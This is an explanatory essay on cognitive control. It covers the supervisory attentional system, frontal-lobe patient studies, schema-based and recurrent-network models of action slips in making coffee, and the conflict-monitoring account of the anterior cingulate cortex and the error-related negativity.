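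*Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* recounts Brenda Milner's finding that patients who had had large parts of their frontal lobes removed perseverated much more than patients whose operations were further back in the brain. The frontal patients kept to the old rule even though the examiner was telling them it was wrong. Baddeley describes an extreme case, RJ, who had damage to both frontal lobes. He made 45 errors, 43 of them perseverative, and never completed a category. RJ also had severe amnesia and some trouble with perception, so a faulty SAS alone can't explain his score. However, *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel, 2019), a much larger study of 328 patients, also linked frontal damage, specifically to the right prefrontal cortex, with more perseverative errors.

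But card sorting requires patients to work out the new rule as well as override the old one. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, discuss a study by Roca and colleagues in which lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was enough to explain why frontal patients sorted cards badly, but not why they had difficulty with some other tests. Separate work found that lower fluid intelligence did not explain poor Stroop performance either, which makes the Stroop results better evidence for a specific problem with control.

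Patients can also fail at card sorting in a way that looks like distractibility, finding the correct rule and then losing track of it although the examiner has not changed it. Norman and Shallice would attribute this and perseveration to the same fault. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* describes a review by Stuss and Levine in which difficulty changing rules is associated mainly with damage to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, and losing the rule with damage to the lower outer part. This is a serious problem for the idea of a single fault, because if one mechanism caused both errors, the kind of error should depend on which schemas were strong at the time, not on where the damage was.

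### Using objects because they are there

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects he put in front of them, which he called utilization behaviour. Most people who are handed a glass without explanation ask what they are supposed to do with it, but these patients used it without asking. Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, note that the patients see no discrepancy between what they do and what they intend, and will say they wanted to use the objects.

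In Norman and Shallice's model, the sight of an object triggers a schema for using it, and a damaged supervisory attentional system does not inhibit that schema. But when a doctor hands someone an object, they might reasonably assume they are meant to use it. In *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989), Shallice and colleagues therefore gave a patient other tasks while objects lay nearby, without drawing his attention to them. He picked them up and used them anyway. He did this most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during those that involved looking and moving.

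Both details fit contention scheduling. While the patient was busy, the schemas for his task could inhibit the schema for using an object, which had little competition in the gaps. A spoken task leaves the hands free, so its schemas would be less likely to inhibit a schema for picking something up.

Later work has been less favourable. Besnard and colleagues, whose results Iaccarino and colleagues review, tested 60 patients with damage in various brain areas and saw no cases of this incidental kind. Three of the 30 frontal patients used objects when the examiner handed them over. Twelve did so in a new procedure, in which they described an everyday activity while the examiner uncovered objects in front of them. The patients who used objects did no worse than the others on tests of control, except that they took longer over the Stroop task. If a single SAS were responsible both for resisting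 objects and for performance on these tests, patients who can't resist an object should also do badly on the tests. One study of frontotemporal dementia found incidental cases in 66% of patients with the form that mainly affects behaviour, while an earlier study of the disease had found no utilization behaviour.

Another explanation, proposed by Frith and colleagues, is that the patients can't represent their own goals, so they have nothing to judge an action against when an object prompts it. This would explain why they are not surprised by what they do. Besnard's group suspects a social problem, in which patients misread what the examiner wants. That is plausible when the examiner hands over a glass, but less so when nobody has mentioned the objects and the patient is supposed to be doing something else.

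### Errands with no reminders

Some patients with frontal lobe damage pass the standard tests but still can't organise an afternoon's activities. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess studied three people with head injuries who scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two of them also did well on a range of frontal lobe tests. Shallice and Burgess gave the patients two sets of simple tasks to complete in 15 to 30 minutes. One was a desk exercise with six parts, and the other was a list of errands in a shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf, with rules for how to do them.

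None of the tasks was difficult, and the patients had the rules written on a card. But they had no cue for when to switch tasks, and they typically spent too long on whatever they were doing. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation, and concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it after a delay unless something in the situation directly signalled it.

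The driver at the junction has the same problem for a few seconds. Little in his surroundings prompts him to turn off, so his intention depends on the SAS. A later experiment by Volle and colleagues, which Shallice and Cipolotti describe, tested a simpler version of this problem. Patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, and could check a stopwatch. Eight patients with damage at the very front of the prefrontal cortex pressed it every 48 seconds on average, compared with every 32 seconds for patients with damage elsewhere. The eight performed normally on similar tasks that did not involve time.

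These results support the idea that people need a special mechanism to act on an intention when nothing prompts them to. But two of the three patients in the errand study had passed other tests that were supposed to depend on the SAS, which is hard to explain if the SAS is one mechanism that is either damaged or intact.

### Is the supervisor a little person in the head?

Baddeley adopted the SAS in the 1980s as part of his theory of working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person thinks. He acknowledges the objection that it is "simply another homunculus". The model limits this inner person to raising and lowering activations. It can't move a limb or choose an action, and it is idle for much of the day. But to add 0.4 to the right schema at the right junction, it still has to know where the driver should go and when to intervene.

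Baddeley thought a homunculus, an imagined agent inside the mind that controls it, could be a useful label for what a theory has not yet explained, as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation and researchers eventually replace it with one. He planned to list its functions and explain them one at a time until the theory no longer needed it. He proposed that these functions are focusing attention, dividing attention between tasks, switching between tasks and working with long-term memory.

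The plan has had mixed results. Dividing attention looks like a separate ability. People with Alzheimer's disease did much worse when they had to follow a moving target and repeat digits at the same time, even after the researchers adjusted each task to suit the individual. In a study of 32 frontal patients, those with disturbed everyday behaviour were worse than the rest at doing two things at once, but no worse at card sorting. Switching between tasks was less promising as a separate ability. Baddeley now thinks people may do it in several ways rather than through a single ability.

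Shallice divided the SAS by looking at which impairments occur together. Shallice and Burgess (1996), in *The domain of supervisory processes and temporal organization of behaviour*, argued that if frontal patients do badly on two tests, but their scores on the two are barely correlated, the tests probably depend on different processes. One example was the Hayling test, in which a person hears a sentence such as "The ship sank very close to the..." and has to finish it with an unrelated word, such as "banana". The Hayling test and the Stroop task both seem to require inhibition, but in a later study of 30 frontal patients, those with damage on the right did much worse than those with damage on the left only on the Hayling test. Healthy people often avoid the need for inhibition by looking round the room and choosing an object before they hear the sentence, a strategy that patients with damage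 towards the front of the brain seldom found.

Shallice and Cipolotti now divide supervision into several processes, which they assign to different parts of the prefrontal cortex. One of these, energising, starts and sustains supervision. In one reaction-time task, patients with damage to the upper part of the inner surface, close to the ACC, took 821 milliseconds on average to respond. Healthy people took 607, and the other patient groups took between 533 and 643. Stuss and colleagues explain the slowness by supposing that a selected schema gradually loses activation over several seconds unless the SAS tops it up. If they are right, people need supervision even to press a button repeatedly, which is not on Norman and Shallice's list of five situations that require it.

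Another process is monitoring. When the wait before a stimulus varies, people usually respond faster after a long wait, because they notice that nothing has happened yet and get ready. Patients with damage to the outer surface of the right prefrontal cortex did not speed up in this way. In a second study, patients with right prefrontal tumours responded 55 milliseconds faster after a long wait when tested before surgery, as healthy people do, but only 10 milliseconds faster when tested after surgery. Patients with tumours on the left sped up less than normal both before and after surgery, so monitoring may not depend on the right side alone.

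Shallice and Cipolotti assign setting up tasks to the left side and keeping intentions to the very front. *The Fractionation of Supervisory Control* (Shallice, 2004) had already proposed a similar scheme, and researchers still use parts of it. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* (2025), for example, starts from a division into energising, monitoring and task-setting. John Duncan disagrees, pointing out that difficult tasks of many kinds activate the same set of frontal and parietal regions. He also sees little agreement among brain-imaging studies about what each region does. Shallice and Cipolotti reply that a region can be active without being necessary, and that damage in different places has different effects.

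Shallice and Cipolotti's evidence is good enough to reject the idea of a single, indivisible supervisor, but they leave open how the parts work together. The evidence does less to address Verbruggen and colleagues' concern about replacing one homunculus with several.

### What brings the supervisor in?

Norman and Shallice list five situations in which a person needs supervision, but Botvinick and colleagues complained that the list does not explain what triggers it. Some items assume that the brain has already detected the need. For instance, an action requires the SAS if it is "judged to be dangerous", but the model does not include a mechanism for making that judgement. Troubleshooting does have a trigger, an unexpected error, but this means supervision begins only after the error has happened.

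The same gap exists in Shallice and Cipolotti's later version, in which the supervisory system intervenes when contention scheduling "cannot cope". Iaccarino and colleagues are more specific, describing the SAS as important in ambiguous situations, where no schema is more active than another. A simple mechanism could detect this by comparing activations, without identifying the right answer.

It would not help the driver, though. At the junction, "drive home" stands at 0.8 and "turn for the fish store" at 0.5. Because "drive home" is well ahead and above its threshold, contention scheduling selects it without difficulty. Norman and Shallice add that a willed act depends on an earlier decision, a conscious knowledge of the goal. The driver decided to go to the fish store before he got into the car, but that decision doesn't make him think of the store when he reaches the junction.

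## Can slips be explained without stored schemas?

Norman and Shallice described their schemas in words and diagrams, so it was hard to check whether competition between schemas would produce the steps of an everyday task in the right order. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention scheduling and the control of routine activities*, turned the theory into a computer simulation of making coffee. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, then trained a neural network on the same task without giving it any schemas. Both programs can complete the task, and both make slips like people's when something disturbs them. In the simulation, an intention is a schema's activation, which other things can also raise, whereas in the network it is part of a running record of what has happened and can fade well before the moment to act on it.

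### A coffee-maker built from schemas

Cooper and Shallice's simulation is a hierarchy of units called schemas. The schema for making coffee is at the top, schemas for parts of the task, such as adding sugar, are below it, and schemas for single actions, such as picking up a spoon, are at the bottom. At each step, a schema gains activation from the schema above it and from objects in view that suit it, and loses activation when competing schemas inhibit it. Its activation also changes slightly at random. Once a schema's activation is high enough, the program selects it, and it then passes activation to the schemas below it.

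Goals keep the steps in order. The unit for pouring gets no activation from above until the packet is open, and "add sugar" stays active until there is sugar in the cup. After each single action, the program inhibits that action's unit so that the next one can take over.

Suppose a program like this could also make tea, which never has cream. With made-up figures, once the sugar is in, "drink" gets 0.5 from the schema for making tea and 0.2 from the sight of the cup. "Add cream" gets nothing from the schema but 0.5 from the carton on the table. The program selects "drink" because its total of 0.7 is higher. If distraction halves the influence of the intention to make tea, the schema gives "drink" only 0.25. Its total falls to 0.45, and the program adds cream to the tea, which is a capture error. A burst of random noise could cause the same error without changing the balance between intention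 and surroundings.

When Cooper and Shallice damaged their simulation, it behaved much like people with action disorganisation syndrome, who after brain damage can no longer carry out the steps of everyday tasks in order. Botvinick and Plaut found the range of errors impressive, but pointed out that different errors required different kinds of damage. Weakening the influence of higher units made the simulation leave steps out, while weakening inhibition made it repeat them. People also return to a part of the task they have already finished, adding sugar, then cream, then sugar again, but the simulation never did this without extra mechanisms. It also did not reproduce the finding that omissions make up a larger share of the errors in patients who make more errors overall.

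They also objected that the hierarchy was assumed from the start, with no explanation of how people learn it. They doubted, too, that everyday tasks divide neatly into schemas. Their example is a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A single schema for adding sugar would not give each customer the right amount, but separate schemas would ignore how much the three routines have in common.

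### A network with no schemas

Botvinick and Plaut's network has input units for the features of the object in view and the object in hand, output units for actions, and 50 internal units in between. Some actions are movements, such as pouring, and others shift the gaze to a new object. On each step, the internal units receive the current input and their own activations from the step before. This loop makes the network "recurrent" and is the only record of what the network has been doing.

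To find the activation *a*ⱼ of a unit, the program takes the activation *a*ᵢ of each unit that feeds into it, multiplies it by the strength *w*ᵢⱼ of the connection, and adds up the results. It then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

*a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ))

A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The most active output unit determines the action. The program then updates the simulated table, for example by turning the water in the cup brown, and the updated table provides the next input.

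In training, the network produced an action at each step of a correct sequence, and a learning rule adjusted the connections when the action was wrong. The training set contained four versions of making coffee, two of making tea, and a collection of single actions. After 20,000 passes through this set, the network made no errors in 300 test runs.

Suppose the network has just stirred sugar into tea. A cup of brown liquid is in view and a spoon is in hand, just as they would be after stirring sugar into coffee. The right next action is to put down the spoon and drink if the task is tea, but to look at the carton if it is coffee that still needs cream. Only the pattern across the internal units distinguishes the two situations, and the two patterns are very similar because the sugar routine is the same in both tasks.

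Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding random noise to the internal units after every action. When noise pushed the tea pattern close enough to the coffee pattern, the network looked at the carton and then added cream. This was its most common error in making tea.

They then retrained the network on different mixtures of the two tasks. The odds of the network adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 (about 13 slips in 100 attempts) when coffee had been five times as common as tea. The more coffee the training included, the less distortion it took to make the network switch from tea to coffee. So the network reproduces the effect of practice on capture errors, although it has no schema for making either drink.

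Most slips appeared where one part of the task ended and another began, but they usually originated several steps earlier. The steps for adding cream are the same whether or not the sugar is already in, so midway through them the network's internal patterns for "sugar added" and "no sugar yet" become more alike. Noise can then more easily turn one into the other. The network's actions remain correct until the cream routine ends and it has to select the next action.

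### Fifty cups of coffee

This led to a prediction about people. If slips happen because people fail to attend at a checkpoint, an interruption should cause the most slips just before it. In the network, a burst of noise near the end of the cream routine caused no errors. The same burst in the middle caused many errors, but they appeared only when the routine ended.

Botvinick and Bylsma tested the prediction on 22 students, in an experiment that Botvinick and Plaut cite in support of their model. Each student made 50 cups of instant coffee in about an hour, and four returned for a second session. They added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they had to keep varying, and stirred after each ingredient. On 80% of the cups, the experimenter stopped the student and gave them a subtraction problem to solve before continuing. Half of these interruptions came just after the student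 poured in the cream or sugar, and half came as the student finished stirring it.

The investigators counted an error when a student reached for an ingredient that was already in the cup, or reached to hand over the cup with an ingredient missing. They counted these reaches even when the student stopped partway.

| Interruption | Cups without an error | Cups with an error | Errors broken off partway |
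|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a routine (after pouring) | 473 | 19 | 4 |
| End of a routine (after stirring) | 467 | 4 | 1 |

Students made errors after about 4% of the interruptions in the middle of a routine and just under 1% of those at the end. The difference was in the predicted direction in 11 of the 13 sessions that contained errors. Interruptions also made students stir twice or forget to stir, which might have led to further errors, but the difference remained when the investigators excluded those cups.

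This counts against the simplest version of the checkpoint account, but the result rests on 23 errors, too few even to establish that interruptions at the end did any harm. At the same error rate, 270 uninterrupted cups would have produced only two or three errors, so finding none is not very surprising.

A defender of checkpoints could also reply that an interruption just after stirring may itself prompt the check, because people returning to the cup have to work out what comes next. If they are interrupted just after pouring in the sugar, they can return, pick up the spoon and stir, and may then continue past the checkpoint without checking. Attention played some part, because in five cases the students stopped a wrong reach before completing it.

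As it stands, Cooper and Shallice's simulation does not predict that interruptions are worse in the middle of a routine. If noise could corrupt its record of completed goals, interruptions might cause errors, but the simulation would need a further change to explain why the middle is worse. The result does not rule out schemas, since a model could have both schemas and a fragile record of context. It also does not test capture errors, in which a stronger habit takes over, because the investigators counted only repetitions and omissions within a single task. Capture errors may arise in some other way.

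### The argument over goals

The two camps debated the question in *Psychological Review*. In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) argued that schemas and goals help cause routine behaviour rather than merely describe it. They presented further simulations and concluded that people could not behave as flexibly as they do without explicit schemas and goals.

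People certainly act as if they have goals. They treat different means to the same end as interchangeable, and they find ways round obstacles. In their original paper, Botvinick and Plaut argued that their network can look goal-directed too, since it keeps sipping until the cup is empty and takes sugar from either a packet or a bowl. The sugar example is weak, because they had trained the network on both. Their better argument was that many routines, such as taking a walk, have no obvious goal. They accepted that people sometimes do have explicit goals, and suggested adding units to represent them. They also conceded that planning, problem solving and correcting errors would probably require additions to the network, which is a large concession for a theory of override because overriding a habit often involves correcting an error.

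People seem to do more than follow learned sequences. In two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people adapted a routine quite readily when circumstances changed, and their choice of action did not depend only on which steps had usually gone together. This favours explanations based on explicit goals. But Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken details of one network for faults in the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks in general can do. The reply is fair, since the failure of one small example does not justify rejecting a whole class of models. It also makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can blame almost any failure on the training set.

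The network was the better model of errors. Noise alone made it produce everyday slips at low levels and the fragmented behaviour of patients at high levels. It sometimes returned to parts of the task it had finished, and omissions made up a growing share of its errors as the noise increased. However, some of this success depended on how Botvinick and Plaut had trained it. The network omitted steps partly because, under heavy noise, it mostly picked things up, put them down and looked around. These actions were especially common in the single-action examples they had added to the training set.

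Cooper and Shallice (2006) held to their position in the last paper of the exchange, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*. Other work has tried to combine the strengths of the two models. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* proposes that a network could learn from rewards, which might make its training more plausible and its behaviour more goal-directed. In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) observed that existing models either could not learn or gave deliberate control no way to intervene, and built a recurrent network that could learn and also allowed deliberate control. Cooper had also worked on the schema simulation, so the two camps no longer disagreed about whether a recurrent network could be a useful model of routine action, though they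 still had to settle how deliberate control acts on such a network.

### Where the intention has to survive

In the schema model, the SAS is separate from the routine and can raise the activation of "turn for the fish store" from 0.5 to 0.9 at the junction, whatever the driver was thinking about a minute earlier. The model does not explain where he keeps the goal until then, but he needs to bring it to mind only once, at the junction.

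Botvinick and Plaut's network has no separate control signal. Its record of context serves that purpose by favouring one response to a stimulus over another, but it must also preserve the intention through all the steps before the choice. The network is most likely to lose the intention when it makes no difference to what the driver does, as during most of the drive, when going to the fish store and going home require the same actions.

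The two models differ on when a passenger's story would be most likely to cause a slip. In Norman and Shallice's model, it would be as the car reaches the junction. If the driver's mind works like the network, a story halfway along the shared road would be riskier, even if the passenger stopped talking well before the junction. The driver could then reach the junction with his full attention on the road and still drive home by mistake, because his record of the trip had already become that of an ordinary drive home.

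## How can a system detect that it needs more control?

Supervisory attention can get the driver to the fish store only if something triggers it before he passes the turn. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain how this happens without assuming a homunculus that decides when control is needed. They wanted a theory of what makes people start exerting control, what makes them exert more or less of it during a task, and what lets them stop once the task has become easy.

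People can't always tell beforehand how much control a task will need. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that attempting a difficult task is often what makes people apply themselves. Botvinick's group later proposed the conflict-monitoring hypothesis, which holds that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) measures conflict during a task and that the brain uses this to judge how much control it needs.

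They chose conflict because many psychologists thought one of the main functions of control was to prevent interference. The brain does many things in parallel, and the pathways involved sometimes cross. Someone who tries to type from dictation while reading aloud does both badly, and may type a word they should have spoken. On this view, when such interference happens, there is probably too little control.

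The idea that conflict triggers control had been around for decades. Daniel Berlyne suggested in 1960 that conflict leads people to change what they attend to. Soar, a computer model of problem solving from the 1980s, starts to work on a problem when it reaches an impasse, for example because it has selected two incompatible rules. But most of this work assumed the link between conflict and control because it seemed sensible or solved a programming problem. Botvinick's group had brain-imaging results to explain and a way to calculate the amount of conflict.

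Their argument gives a reason to treat conflict as a sign of too little control, but it does not show that too little control always produces conflict.

### Putting a number on conflict

In a neural network, negative connections join the units that stand for incompatible responses, so that each unit suppresses the other. Conflict in such a network is the simultaneous activation of units that inhibit each other. Berlyne had set out three requirements for a measure of it:

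- it should rise as the competing representations become more active
- it should rise with the number of competitors
- it should be greatest when the competitors are equally active.

Many formulas would do. Berlyne multiplied the average activation by entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the alternatives. To use his formula, the group would have had to convert activations into probabilities, which needs further assumptions. They used a quantity called energy instead, which John Hopfield had defined for neural networks in 1982:

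*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two units, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and the sums run over all the units of interest, such as those for the possible responses.

Suppose two response units inhibit each other with a strength of −1. The sum contains *a*₁*a*₂ × (−1) and *a*₂*a*₁ × (−1), and the minus sign in front makes the total positive, so the energy is *E* = 2*a*₁*a*₂, twice the product of the two activations. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) point out in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that the formula counts every pair twice. They counted each pair once, which halves the values but does not change which of two trials has more conflict.

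| Activations of the two units | Energy from the formula | Counting the pair once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the activations add up to 1, but the evenly matched pair has almost three times as much conflict. The last row has no conflict, however active the first unit is, because its rival is inactive. Adding a third unit at 0.5 to the first row would create three pairs instead of one and triple the energy.

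Energy depends on how active the two units are as well as how evenly matched they are. By the full formula, two units at 0.9 and 0.5 have an energy of 0.90, while two units at 0.5 have an energy of 0.50. A strong response and a moderately active competitor can therefore produce more conflict than two equally weak responses.

### Adding a monitor to existing networks

Brain-imaging studies had found ACC activity when people overrode a prepotent response, chose among several acceptable responses, or made errors. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to know whether conflict could explain all three findings. For each finding, they took a published neural network and added a single unit whose activation equalled the energy among the network's output units. They left the original settings unchanged, so they could not adjust them to match the brain data. However, members of the group had helped build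 some of the networks, and they acknowledged choosing networks based on assumptions they shared about how the mind works.

To model overriding, they used a network that performs the Stroop task. Some of its units represent ink colours and others represent words, and both groups feed the units for the possible responses. The connections from words are stronger. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)* uses a later version of the network, in which the connections have a strength of 2.5 for words and 1.5 for colours. Two more units represent the task, one for naming colours and one for reading words, and each favours the matching pathway. Without these two units, the network would read the word.

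When the network receives the word GREEN in red ink, the word activates the response "green" and the ink activates "red", and for a time both are active. The added unit was therefore more active on incongruent trials like this one than on congruent trials, or on neutral trials, where the word does not name a competing colour. Imaging studies had found the same difference in the ACC.

When the modellers weakened the network's colour-naming unit, conflict on incongruent trials reached a higher peak. So if the ACC measures conflict, it should be most active on these trials when a person's attention to the ink is weakest, whereas if it exerts control, as many researchers believed, it should be most active when that attention is strongest. In 2000, Cameron Carter and others in the group tested this by varying how often incongruent trials appeared, since people focus less on the ink when such trials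 are rare. ACC activity on incongruent trials was higher in the blocks where they were rare.

This result favours the view that the ACC is a monitor rather than a controller, but the ACC could instead have been exerting last-minute control to rescue a badly prepared response. Botvinick's group admitted that the imaging data could not exclude this explanation, but objected that it would require a second, faster control system, for which they knew of no independent evidence.

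Several studies had also found more ACC activity for congruent colour words than for neutral stimuli, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation because a congruent word and its ink call for the same response. The group suggested that people are tempted to read a congruent word, which creates conflict between the tasks of reading and colour naming rather than between two responses. That may be right, but the theory becomes harder to refute if researchers can propose conflict at another level whenever they find none between responses.

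#### Choosing among acceptable answers

The second simulation involved no habit to override. In many imaging studies, participants had to produce a word, such as a verb to go with a noun. The ACC became active even though they had several good answers and no wrong one to resist. Its activity was no longer detectable once they had rehearsed their answers to the same list of nouns, but it returned when they got a new list.

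Botvinick and colleagues used a 1981 network that recognises four-letter words to simulate a similar task, completing a word from its first letters. The network's three layers of units represent the lines that make up letters, whole letters and words, and the word units inhibit one another. The researchers presented 20 words, either whole or with only the first two letters, and measured energy in the word layer.

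A whole word such as FISH caused only a brief rise in conflict, because FISH soon suppressed similar words such as FIST. The letters FI alone activated FISH, FIND, FINE, FIRE and others at once, and conflict was higher and lasted much longer. Sometimes two words tied, which might have inflated this difference, but it remained when the modellers added connections that broke the ties.

According to the theory, a cue should produce less conflict if one answer comes to mind much more readily than the rest. Two imaging studies of verb generation supported this. The ACC was more active for nouns that had no clearly dominant verb. It was also more active when people gave a weakly associated verb, such as "hear" for "bell", than when they gave an obvious one, such as "ring". The second result depends on what people answered as well as on which noun they saw, and a general explanation based on task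 difficulty would not obviously have predicted it.

Hofmann, Tamm and colleagues (2016) used the same approach for strings of letters that are not words. In *Conflict monitoring engages the mediofrontal cortex during nonword processing*, they measured conflict by adding up the products of activation for all pairs of word units in another reading network.

#### Errors in the flanker task

The third network performs a flanker task with the letters H and S. It has units for each letter in the left, centre and right positions, three attention units that can favour one position, and a response unit for each letter. The program adds random noise to every unit at every step, and the network gives whichever response first reaches a threshold. Usually the noise is harmless, but sometimes it activates the wrong response early enough that it reaches the threshold before the correct one.

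In 500 simulated trials, conflict was greater and lasted longer on errors than on correct responses. This difference appeared within both congruent and incongruent trials, so it did not arise only because errors are more common on incongruent trials. On error trials, conflict began to rise just before the response and peaked shortly after it.

### Why conflict comes before a correct response but after an error

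Suppose the display is HHSHH, so the correct response is S, and the network responds when a unit's activation reaches 0.6. The activations in this table are invented, and conflict is the product of the two units' activations.

| Moment | Correct trial: S, H | Conflict | Error trial: S, H | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.04 |
| At the response | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.06 |
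| Shortly after | 0.8, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 |

On the correct trial, the flankers activate H early, while the central letter activates S. The two compete until S wins. The network keeps processing the display after it has responded, which strengthens S and suppresses what is left of H, so the conflict is over.

On the error trial, H reaches the threshold before the network has properly processed the central letter. S is barely active at that point, so there is little conflict before the response. The network continues to process the display after the response, and the central letter gradually activates S while H is still active. Conflict therefore peaks after the mistake.

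This gives a new explanation of the ERN, which peaks about a tenth of a second after an error begins. Most researchers had attributed it to a mechanism that compares the actual response with the correct one. In the conflict account, the brain does not need this comparison, because the correct response becomes active by itself and conflicts with the wrong one. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, worked this out in detail with the flanker network. They subtracted conflict on correct trials from conflict on error trials and found that the difference peaked 80 milliseconds after the response.

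Recordings from people also suggest that the two responses overlap. In a 1999 experiment by Gehring and Fencsik, participants responded to one letter with one hand and to another letter with the other, while the experimenters recorded muscle activity in both. People often corrected a mistake so quickly that the correct hand began to act before the wrong one had finished, and the ERN coincided with this overlap. In another study, participants had to wait two seconds before responding. Their errors produced no ERN, as one would expect if the competition had ended before they responded.

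Some critics argued that if the ERN reflects conflict, a similar wave should follow correct responses on incongruent trials, and usually none does. Yeung and colleagues replied that on correct trials the conflict comes before the response. They proposed that the N2, a negative wave that appears about 250 milliseconds after a flanker display and is larger on incongruent trials, reflects this earlier conflict. They predicted that the N2 and the ERN would have a similar distribution over the scalp and a similar source in the brain, but that the N2 would come before the response and the ERN after it. An experiment with 16 students confirmed these predictions. The evidence about timing is stronger than the evidence about the source, because EEG locates brain activity only roughly.

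The simulation also explained why Scheffers and Coles had found in 2000 that the ERN was larger after errors on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, even though congruent displays seem to involve less conflict. After someone has wrongly responded H to SSSSS, every letter in the display supports S, so the correct response builds up faster than it would with HHSHH and conflicts more strongly with the error.

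Yeung and colleagues then found that a network that checked for conflict after each response could detect its own errors about as reliably as people do. In a 2002 study, young adults signalled 79% of their errors when they had a second before the next stimulus. People also correct more of their errors when the stimulus stays in view for longer, which supports the idea that they notice errors because they are still processing the stimulus. In the flanker task, at least, a person could catch an error without comparing the action with the intention behind it, because the display keeps activating the right answer. Norman had argued that the mind must make this comparison to catch a slip.

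The conflict account does not explain every wave of this kind. Some studies have recorded small negative waves after correct responses, when the network has almost no conflict, and Yeung and colleagues accept that their model can't explain them. A similar wave appears when a signal informs people of an error they did not know they had made, and Botvinick and colleagues found it hard to see how conflict could cause it. They treated conflict monitoring as one of several related functions of the ACC, partly for this reason and partly because pain also activates the region. Other researchers have proposed entirely different explanations of the ERN.

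### Errors and correct responses in the same place

If the ACC responds to errors only because they involve conflict, the same part of it should respond when people experience conflict but get the answer right. The group had tested this in a 1998 fMRI experiment led by Carter. Thirteen people watched a series of letters and pressed one key whenever an X followed an A, and another for everything else. In 70% of the pairs, the letters were an A and then an X, so people came to expect an X after an A and to associate X with the first key.

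Two kinds of pair went against these expectations. When an A came before a letter other than X, people had prepared the wrong key. When an X followed a letter other than A, the X itself prompted the wrong key. People made errors on about 6% of each kind, compared with less than 2% of the other pairs. To get enough errors to study, the experimenters also ran a version with badly degraded letters, in which the error rate rose to about 30%.

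The ACC was more active when people made errors, and also when they responded correctly to the two conflicting kinds of pair. The experimenters had chosen a region of 39 small blocks of brain tissue before they analysed the data. Eleven of the blocks responded significantly to conflict, and ten of these also responded to errors. Three other areas, in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex, responded to errors but not significantly to conflict.

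This is good evidence against the view that the ACC responds only to errors. It is weaker evidence that a single mechanism produces both responses, because each block contains many nerve cells, and some might respond to errors and others to conflict. fMRI also could not test the theory's more distinctive prediction, that the conflict comes before a correct response and after an error.

The comparison also grouped the very common A–X pairs with the low-conflict trials, so the ACC may partly have been responding to how rare the other pairs were. According to the conflict theory, rarity itself causes conflict. *A computational model of anterior cingulate function in speeded response tasks* (Jones, Cho and colleagues, 2002) describes a network that carries over some activation from recent trials, which gives a frequent response a head start when a rare one is required. The network's conflict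 was higher on rare trials in three tasks, as ACC activity had been in people. This makes the theory more general, but it also means such tasks cannot easily separate conflict from surprise.

### What remains of the homunculus

The monitor in these simulations can be very simple. It only registers when units that inhibit each other are active at the same time, using activations already present in the network. It has no access to the instructions or to which response is right. Botvinick and colleagues did not model how nerve cells might do this, but they suggested some simple ways. For example, competing groups of cells might all excite a shared pool of inhibitory cells. The pool would be most active when several competitors were active at once, so the ACC would only have to track the pool's activity.

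This improves on a supervisor that steps in when routine selection "cannot cope", because it replaces a judgement with a quantity. It also begins to answer all three of the group's questions, since control could increase when conflict rises and relax when conflict falls.

However, the modeller still has to decide which responses are incompatible, and does so by choosing the network's connections. In the Princeton version of the Stroop network, for instance, each response unit inhibits the other through a connection of strength −2. If the connection were +1, two units at 0.5 would have an energy of −0.50, and the same activity would count as agreement instead of conflict.

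Jones and colleagues explain that responses can be incompatible for physical reasons or because of the task. Nobody can say "red" and "green" at the same moment. But a participant in a flanker experiment could easily press both keys, and the two responses conflict only because the experimenter asked for one. People presumably learn such constraints through changes in the brain's connections, but the 2001 theory does not explain how. This omission matters more in everyday life, where no experimenter specifies which actions are incompatible. Someone making tea can easily add cream and then drink it. For a monitor to register conflict between the two actions, the person's brain must already treat them as alternatives.

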